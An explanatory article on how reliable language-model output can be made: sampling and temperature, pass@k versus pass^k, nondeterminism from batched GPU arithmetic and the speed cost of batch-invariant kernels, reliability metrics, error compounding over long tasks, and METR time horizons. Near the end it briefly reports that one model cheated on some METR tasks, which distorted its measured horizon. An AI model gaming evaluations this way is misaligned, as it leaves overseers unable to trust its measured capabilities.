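# How Reliable Language-Model Output Can Be Made, and What Each Gain Costs

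## How language models generate text and how reliability is counted

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Software picks one of those words, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service agents all generate text this way.

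A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone asks again in the same words. Conventional engineering rarely allows this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The question here is whether a system that includes a random generator can be made to almost never fail, and what that would require.

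A system can be reliable even when its parts are not. Digital memory and communication lines lose and flip bits all the time, but error correction works so well that users can treat the machine as deterministic. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) draw this parallel in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and argue that computing with language also needs error correction. How well the comparison holds depends on the kinds of errors language models make.

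### From probabilities to text

Strictly, models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

Their running example is the text "So long and thanks for". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

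Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so "all" is drawn 44 times in a hundred. When it is, the software appends it to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of any longer continuation is likewise the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the text before it.

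A setting known as temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. Low temperatures push probability towards the leading token, and high ones flatten the distribution, as Jurafsky and Martin show with the same four words:

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
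| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same text every time for the same input, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive, so developers seldom use it with large models. Plain sampling at temperature 1 produces strange sentences because the vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough to turn up regularly. Practical settings lie between these two temperatures.

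The probabilities describe how text is likely to continue, but they don't directly measure whether it is true. If the most likely continuation is false, greedy decoding will produce it on every run.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train it on problems with clearly right answers, such as mathematics, and reward correct responses. Text generation otherwise works the same way. The model samples the steps as tokens, and the final answer depends on which steps it happens to produce. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than models without this training, although reliability improved less than accuracy. They also note that users cannot set the temperature of these models, so the provider chooses the amount of randomness.

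An agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. In one common design, ReAct, the model writes a thought and then an action, receives the result as more text, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run in which an agent has to find out what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was made for. The agent searches for the remote and learns that the program was Front Row. It finds no exact match for "Front Row", so it searches for "Front Row (software)" and finds the answer, the keyboard's function keys.

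An agent's harness is the software that runs this loop, passing the model's calls to tools and the results back to the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the model and harness as one unit for testing. It also distinguishes what an agent writes from what it achieves. An agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Because each result feeds into the next step, an early mistake can affect later steps, so the arithmetic of long tasks needs separate treatment.

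### Success rates and nines

The basic measure of reliability is the success rate, p, which is the probability that one attempt at a given task is correct. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines p for a particular task, agent configuration and grader, where the grader is the procedure that marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. Changing any of these can change p.

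Graders need closer checking than they usually get. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of 50 airline tasks out of a customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in them. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing, although it had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result. Such flaws hardly matter when an agent succeeds half the time, but at 99.9%, one wrong reference answer among a thousand questions can account for every recorded failure.

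Engineers count high success rates in nines:

| Nines | Success rate | Failures in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 100,000 |
| Two | 99% | 10,000 |
| Three | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Four | 99.99% | 100 |
| Five | 99.999% | 10 |

Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold, so five nines means a hundred times fewer failures than three. The two would look the same on an ordinary benchmark chart. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied small models solving variants of school arithmetic problems, taking the majority answer from repeated runs. On one problem template, two models both exceeded 99.9% accuracy, yet one failed about 254 times in a million and the other about 614.

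A count of nines also needs a unit. The aviation target is a rate per flight hour, while benchmark scores are rates per task, and a task may take seconds or days.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures extend the success rate to repeated attempts. For one task and k independent attempts:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, spoken "pass hat k", is the probability that all of them succeed, p^k.

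With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or 0.99999999, and pass^8 is 0.9^8, about 0.43. The agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but more than half the time it will also fail at least once. Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states explicitly and many benchmark reports do not.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thinks pass@k mostly makes weak systems look better than they are. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), his example is an agent that rolls a twenty-sided die and succeeds on only one face. It succeeds 5% of the time but scores 99.4% on pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 rolls. He makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person in the loop. If a test suite can pick out the one good program among a hundred, a high pass@k becomes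 a high success rate for the combined system, and the extra attempts only add to the cost of running it. Without such a check, someone still has to find the good answer.

In customer service, by contrast, every customer expects the right result the first time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, for this setting. It tested models on simulated retail and airline help desks, with a language model playing the customer. An attempt succeeded if the database ended in the correct state and the customer had received the necessary information. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Current models are far stronger but still inconsistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores for passing at least one of three attempts were two to three times their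 scores for passing all three.

Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task n times and estimate pass^k from the number of successes, c. The standard estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and nine of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 0.20. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power would give 0.43, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average because it treats reused runs as new ones.

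### Chance errors and systematic errors

If the GPT-4o agent in the old result had a 61% chance of success on every retail task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, since 0.61^8 is roughly 0.02. The measured figure was more than ten times as high, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which the average doesn't show. For the same reason, pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged.

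Two imaginary models both score 90% but fail in different ways. Model A has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each question. Model B always answers the same nine-tenths of the questions correctly and always gets the remaining tenth wrong.

| | Model A: fails any question a tenth of the time | Model B: always fails the same tenth of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
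| pass@8 | 99.999999% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues that averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It is 0 when every task has an even chance of success and 1 when each task always ends the same way, right or wrong. In their tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, outcome consistency stayed low throughout, so real agents behave much like Model A.

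Model A makes chance errors, wrong answers to questions it usually gets right, which another sample would probably correct. Model B makes systematic errors, wrong answers that recur on most attempts at the same input. If p is the probability of passing a given task, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result equals the average of p(1 − p), which is noise between runs, plus the variance of p across tasks. The total variance is 0.09 for both models, but it comes entirely from noise between runs for Model A and entirely from differences between tasks for Model B.

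Real models fall somewhere between, and a task that a model gets right about half the time doesn't fit clearly into either group. But systematic errors can be concentrated on very specific inputs. Kim and colleagues used a problem about a juggler with 168 balls, half of them golf balls, which asks how many golf balls are blue if a given fraction of them are. When the fraction was 2/7, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, running at low reasoning effort, tended to multiply wrongly, in one case answering 12 instead of 24. That fraction accounted for about 82% of the model's failures on the problem template. For another model and another problem, a single input value accounted for 86%. Taking a vote over more samples reduced the scattered failures but left these in place.

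A model's average success rate can rise because it succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, or because it can solve new ones. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, a further round of training by reward, on about 500 business tasks. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, although it fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. With five attempts per task, however, there was no longer a statistically significant difference between the two versions in how often at least one attempt succeeded, and with twenty attempts they were almost level. Training probably made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, but hardly increased the number it could solve at all. The average success rate alone would not have shown this, though the evidence comes from only one model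 on one benchmark.

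## Repeatable output, correct output and dependable behaviour

Engineers now know how to make a language model deterministic, but that alone makes it neither correct nor dependable. The imaginary Model B gives the same answers every time, and a tenth of them are wrong. Dependability is broader than determinism or correctness. It covers how a system behaves when users reword their requests or tools fail, whether it signals that it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its mistakes do.

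### Why temperature zero still gives varying text

A model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the outputs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

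Rounding makes this possible. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again after rounding. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

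The main cause of this variation is other people's requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the graphics processor (GPU) gives a + b to one processor and c + d to another, then combines the results. With four requests, there is enough work to keep the processors busy, so a single processor adds all four numbers in sequence. Users can't see how busy the server is, so to them the output seems to vary for no reason. A popular explanation blames the GPU's many cores, which may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical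 to the last bit.

Some kernels give varying results even when the batch size stays the same. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a small Qwen model on one request at a time and still got different texts. At the 280th step, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, so a different token had the highest logit. The variation stopped when they switched off one of the GPU maker's standard kernels.

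Changes this small affect the output only when two tokens are nearly tied, but every later token depends on the one chosen. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they diverged almost immediately.

A model may choose the same answer across runs even when its wording changes. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, now old, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. In a task about joke versions of band and film names, GPT-4o never wrote the same text all ten times for any question, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95% of them. On some other tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. For an agent,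 a changed token can mean a changed action. When Qi and colleagues varied the other requests in the batch, the model generated a different tool call on 2 of 188 test queries. If one version of each call is wrong, that is too many errors for a system aiming at 99.9% reliability.

### Fixing the order of arithmetic, and the cost in speed

Batch-invariant computation removes the variation by making every kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a typical model, the operations that need this treatment are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all involve long sums. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But the fixed order prevents the kernels from always dividing the work in the fastest way. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds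 with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention kernel.

Measurements from 2026 differ widely:

- Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, raised the time for one generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. It cut throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, by up to 74%.
- Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24–36% of throughput in SGLang, a rival program.
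- *EigenAI* (2026) gives a figure of about 1.8% extra delay on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as minimal.

The last two teams wrote kernels for their own systems, so much of the overhead in other systems may come from limited optimisation.

Batch-invariant kernels also slow down requests that don't need them. In one test by Gond and colleagues, eleven simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens per second. When one request required determinism, SGLang had to process all eleven with the slower kernels, and speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with ordinary kernels, then recomputes short stretches in a fixed arrangement and replaces any tokens that differ. Only the request that needs determinism goes through this check, and the same eleven requests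 ran at 911 tokens per second.

Other designs keep the ordinary kernels and control the batch. Zhao and colleagues process prompts one at a time and then pad every generation batch to 256 places, so the kernels always divide the work the same way. This brought the 88.4 milliseconds down to 32.6, but the padding wastes computation on a quiet server, where most of the places are empty. Qi and colleagues fix the dimensions of the batch and the position of the protected request within it. Their faster version added only 0.5–0.8% to the delay of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and took less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

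Repeatable output doesn't require temperature zero either. Sampling uses random numbers from a generator that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Zhao and colleagues gave each request its own generator and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. All 32 test prompts produced identical tokens whether they ran alone or in a batch of 32, though the test covered only the first eight tokens of each response.

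The guarantee applies only while the model, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs stay the same, so an upgrade can change the output. Repeatability still helps developers find bugs and compare versions. The documentation for vLLM's *batch invariance* mode also lists reinforcement learning (training by reward) among its uses. In one such training run, Thinking Machines Lab found that tiny numerical differences between the software generating the answers and the software updating the model made the reward collapse partway through. Training went smoothly when the two matched exactly, though a statistical correction also worked.

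### The same answer can be the same mistake

Both birthplaces the Qwen model gave for Feynman are right, since Queens is part of New York City, so its output varied without being wrong. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, which does more harm.

Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could claim a refund within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A deterministic chatbot that made this mistake would have given the same wrong answer to every customer who typed the same question.

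Determinism changes the kind of error a model makes more than the number. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer and assigns the right token a probability of 0.6. Sampling gets the question wrong four times in ten, while greedy decoding always gets it right. If the right token has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6, greedy decoding always gets it wrong. Fixing the seed at a higher temperature has a similar effect, because the first answer drawn is repeated every time. Each question then has a success rate of either 0 or 1, as with Model B, so chance errors either disappear or become systematic.

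When two possible next words are nearly tied, the result can be arbitrary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. Rounding can determine which word is chosen, and a batch-invariant kernel only ensures that the choice is the same each time. Determinism also applies only to identical inputs, so adding a comma may change the output.

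### The case for keeping the variation

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should not aim for determinism by default, because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs and a single fixed output hides this uncertainty. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt failed substantially more often across repeated samples and reworded prompts. Some abilities that appeared as models grew larger were visible only with sampling. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning lost accuracy when every line had to be the same. Tests that used one output per prompt tended to miss rare but dangerous outputs, such as instructions that a model should refuse to give.

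These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer. If a harmful response turns up once in a thousand samples, a single run will miss it 99.9% of the time, and a service with millions of users will still produce it. But they aren't reasons to avoid repeatable computation. Joshi and colleagues define bit-for-bit determinism as excluding sampling, but seeded sampling can be both varied and repeatable. A developer can run a question with forty seeds, get forty different lines of reasoning and reproduce any of them later. This largely answers the objection about reasoning, and the objection about testing becomes a reason to use many seeds and wordings.

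The worry that repeatable output hides uncertainty is harder to dismiss. People often check a doubtful answer by asking again. If a product always uses the same seed, the second answer will match the first however unsure the model was, and users may take the match as confirmation. Leaving the arithmetic uncontrolled is a poor remedy because the resulting variation depends partly on how busy the server is. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise.

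They suggest two weaker aims. The first is that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same from one set of runs to the next. The second, semantic stability, is that the meaning or the result stays the same even if the words change. Semantic stability is closer to what most users need. For example, a customer who is owed a refund doesn't care how an agent words the confirmation, as long as the refund arrives.

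### Measuring dependable behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues built their measures of dependability from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control. They group twelve metrics under four headings:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: the outcome, the kinds of action taken, the order of the actions, and the time and money used |
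| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, changes to data formats or tool interfaces, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Stated confidence against actual success, the ability of confidence to separate successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a broken rule, and the severity of the violations that occur |

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task with p = 0.5 therefore scores 0, one with p = 0.9 scores 0.8² = 0.64, and one with p = 1 scores 1.

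A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, so the metric is meaningful only alongside accuracy. A developer could reach a perfect score by making both the agent and its test environment deterministic, without getting any more tasks right. The score is also coarse when evaluators run each task only a few times. With five runs, one failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. For a task whose true success rate is 0.9, the score from five runs averages about 0.71 rather than 0.64, so small samples make agents look more consistent than they are.

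Predictability needs more than one measure because confidence can be right on average and still be useless. A code-reviewing agent that is correct 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which of its reviews to trust. A second agent, equally accurate, states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The Brier score reflects this difference because it is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 0.21 for the first agent and about 0.03 for the second. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

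The robustness metrics are ratios. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when prompts are reworded, prompt robustness is 0.9. Such a ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it had passed and pass five it had failed, the agent will score 1, although many users would find it unreliable.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98. Because this kind of average can make a rare disaster look harmless, the researchers report safety separately from their overall reliability score.

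### What the tests of 15 models found

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have verified answers. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where users could set it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every task. In separate tests, the researchers made tools and logins fail with a probability of 0.2 and changed the names and formats the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

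Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because the customer service tasks in τ-bench follow clearer procedures than the open-ended research in GAIA. The separate dimensions of reliability changed at different rates.

Consistency was among the agents' weakest areas. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their token and compute use varied greatly, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model varies more between runs because it has more ways to solve a problem. If that is right, scaling up a model can make it more accurate without making it more consistent.

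Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, for instance by trying again, but rewording requests caused more trouble. Some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others, and the newest were generally only a little better. An agent can recover from a broken connection and then fail because a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This may be because a failed tool returns an error message, while an unusual phrase gives the agent no warning that something is wrong.

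Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did particularly well. But the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not clearly improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Abstention depends on this ability, because an agent can pass doubtful cases to a person only if it can recognise them.

The most recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Serious violations were rare, though one unauthorised disclosure of personal data could do more harm than many small mistakes.

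### How far the evidence goes

The study used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and only 26 airline tasks. It ran each benchmark with a single harness, and another might have produced different results. A language model judged the safety violations, so those figures depend on how reliable its judgments are. Running at temperature zero removes a large source of variation, so agents that work best at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the study suggests.

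Some of the measured inconsistency may have come from outside the agents. Web pages can change between runs, and so can the replies of the language model that plays τ-bench's customer. Errors in the benchmark also affected measured calibration, which looked much better on the 26 verified tasks than on the full set of 50, because a wrong reference answer makes a confident and correct agent appear overconfident. Consistency and robustness were not generally better on the verified tasks, so wrong reference answers probably don't explain the weak results on those two measures.

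A more basic objection is that separate reliability metrics are unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. A model that is always right is always consistent, and it can safely state 100% confidence. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Until models are perfectly accurate, two with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as Models A and B do. Developers can debug Model B's failures or avoid giving it those tasks because it fails on the same ones each time, but they can't do that when the failures change from run to run.

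The arithmetic supports both sides. At 90% accuracy, outcome consistency can lie anywhere between Model A's 0.64 and Model B's 1, so the metric adds a good deal of information. At 99% the lowest possible value is 0.96, and at 99.9% it is above 0.99, so outcome consistency becomes nearly redundant as accuracy rises. Robustness and severity remain informative, because high accuracy on one set of wordings does not guarantee high accuracy on others, and the one remaining failure in a thousand could be a misnamed folder or a deleted database.

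Specialists in conventional reliability have reached a similar view. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, and that a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under them. They adopt the four dimensions and add recoverability and governability for systems that act or keep memories. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and restrict the system over time. They would also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools requires retesting the affected parts.

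In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and the language model presents it as current. A technician follows it and the repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

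## How errors add up over long tasks

In the failed repair, a single outdated document spoiled everything the technician did afterwards. A longer task has more steps where such an error can occur, so a system that is reliable over ten steps may be very unreliable over a thousand.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this into a general argument against language models in talks in 2023. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the text can never return. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

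### The arithmetic of a thousand steps

The same formula applies to an agent if n counts its actions:

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, the agent must get about 99.999% of its steps right, which is one error in 100,000 steps. The success rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, which is the number of steps multiplied by the error rate per step. When the expected number is one, the success rate is about 37% whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

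*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives an optimistic reading of the same formula. The number of steps that a model completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), which is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long.

### Where the assumptions fail

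The formula is exact if errors are independent, the error rate is constant, every step matters and mistakes are never corrected. Real output breaks all four assumptions, which can make reliability higher or lower than the formula predicts.

At many tokens, the model could choose differently without making the answer wrong. Both ways of giving Feynman's birthplace were right, and most words in an essay have acceptable alternatives. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei argue that errors cluster at "key tokens", perhaps 5–10% of the text, where the model makes a decision that shapes what follows. The other tokens become easier to predict as the text gets longer.

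Clustering errors on a few decisive tokens doesn't by itself make a long answer much more reliable. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains 50 decisive tokens. If the model gets each of those right 99.9% of the time, the whole answer is right 95% of the time. But if 0.1% is the average error rate over all the tokens, and every error falls on the 50 decisive ones, each of them has an error rate of 2%. The answer is then right 36% of the time, almost the same as if the errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens. Long outputs become more reliable only if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text, or if developers can make the model especially accurate on those tokens.

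Errors aren't independent either, because some tasks are harder for a model than others. If a model never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 0.2% per step on the other half, its average error rate is 0.1%, and the formula predicts that it will complete 37% of 1,000-step tasks. It actually completes 57%, because it completes all of the easy tasks and 14% of the hard ones. For a given average error rate, differences in error rate between tasks always raise the share of faultless runs.

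Assuming a constant error rate can overstate how reliable a model is over a long task. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn told it which words' numbers to add to a running total. They counted a step as correct if the model updated the total properly, even if the total was already wrong. Most models were nearly perfect at the first step, but their accuracy fell as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones.

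Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To find out whether the models' own mistakes also mattered, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the more new errors the models made. Language models continue the text they are given, so a text full of mistakes is likely to lead to another. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before each answer largely did. Reasoning also allowed them to carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

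The weakest assumption is that the text can never recover from an error. Reasoning models often correct steps they got wrong, and coding agents can run tests and fix whatever fails. If a model repairs nine in ten errors before they do any harm, an error rate of 0.1% per step effectively falls to 0.01%, and the success rate over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Meyerson and colleagues used voting to correct each step, and their system completed more than a million steps without an error. But a model can repair a mistake only if something reveals it and the damage is reversible. An agent can't take back an email the way it can rewrite a faulty function.

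LeCun's argument therefore shows that long outputs leave little room for error, not that they must fail. If failures are independent, a system that has to succeed 99% of the time can make only one unrepaired, fatal error in about a hundred complete tasks, however many steps each task has.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one agent may edit a file in a single action and another in twenty. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its suite of 228 tasks covers mainly software work (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Typically, about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate.

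METR then runs an agent on each task, six times under its current procedure, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which p = 0.5 and p = 0.8. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, these were 59 and 15 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The model would therefore have a 33% chance on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour one.

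A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. If all thousand answers must be right, LeCun's formula applies unmodified, because later problems offer no chance to discover a mistake in an earlier one.

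Horizons have grown very quickly. The first four rows below come from METR's update, which enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
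| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

On this suite, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every 131 days from 2023. The intervals are wide for the longest horizons because only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those.

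When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only five tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A month later METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

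METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The human times are still a source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore much better established than the length of task that any one model can handle.

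### A half-life for agents

A 50% success rate is easy to measure but too low for most unsupervised work. Estimating how long a task a model can complete 99% of the time requires extending a curve well beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

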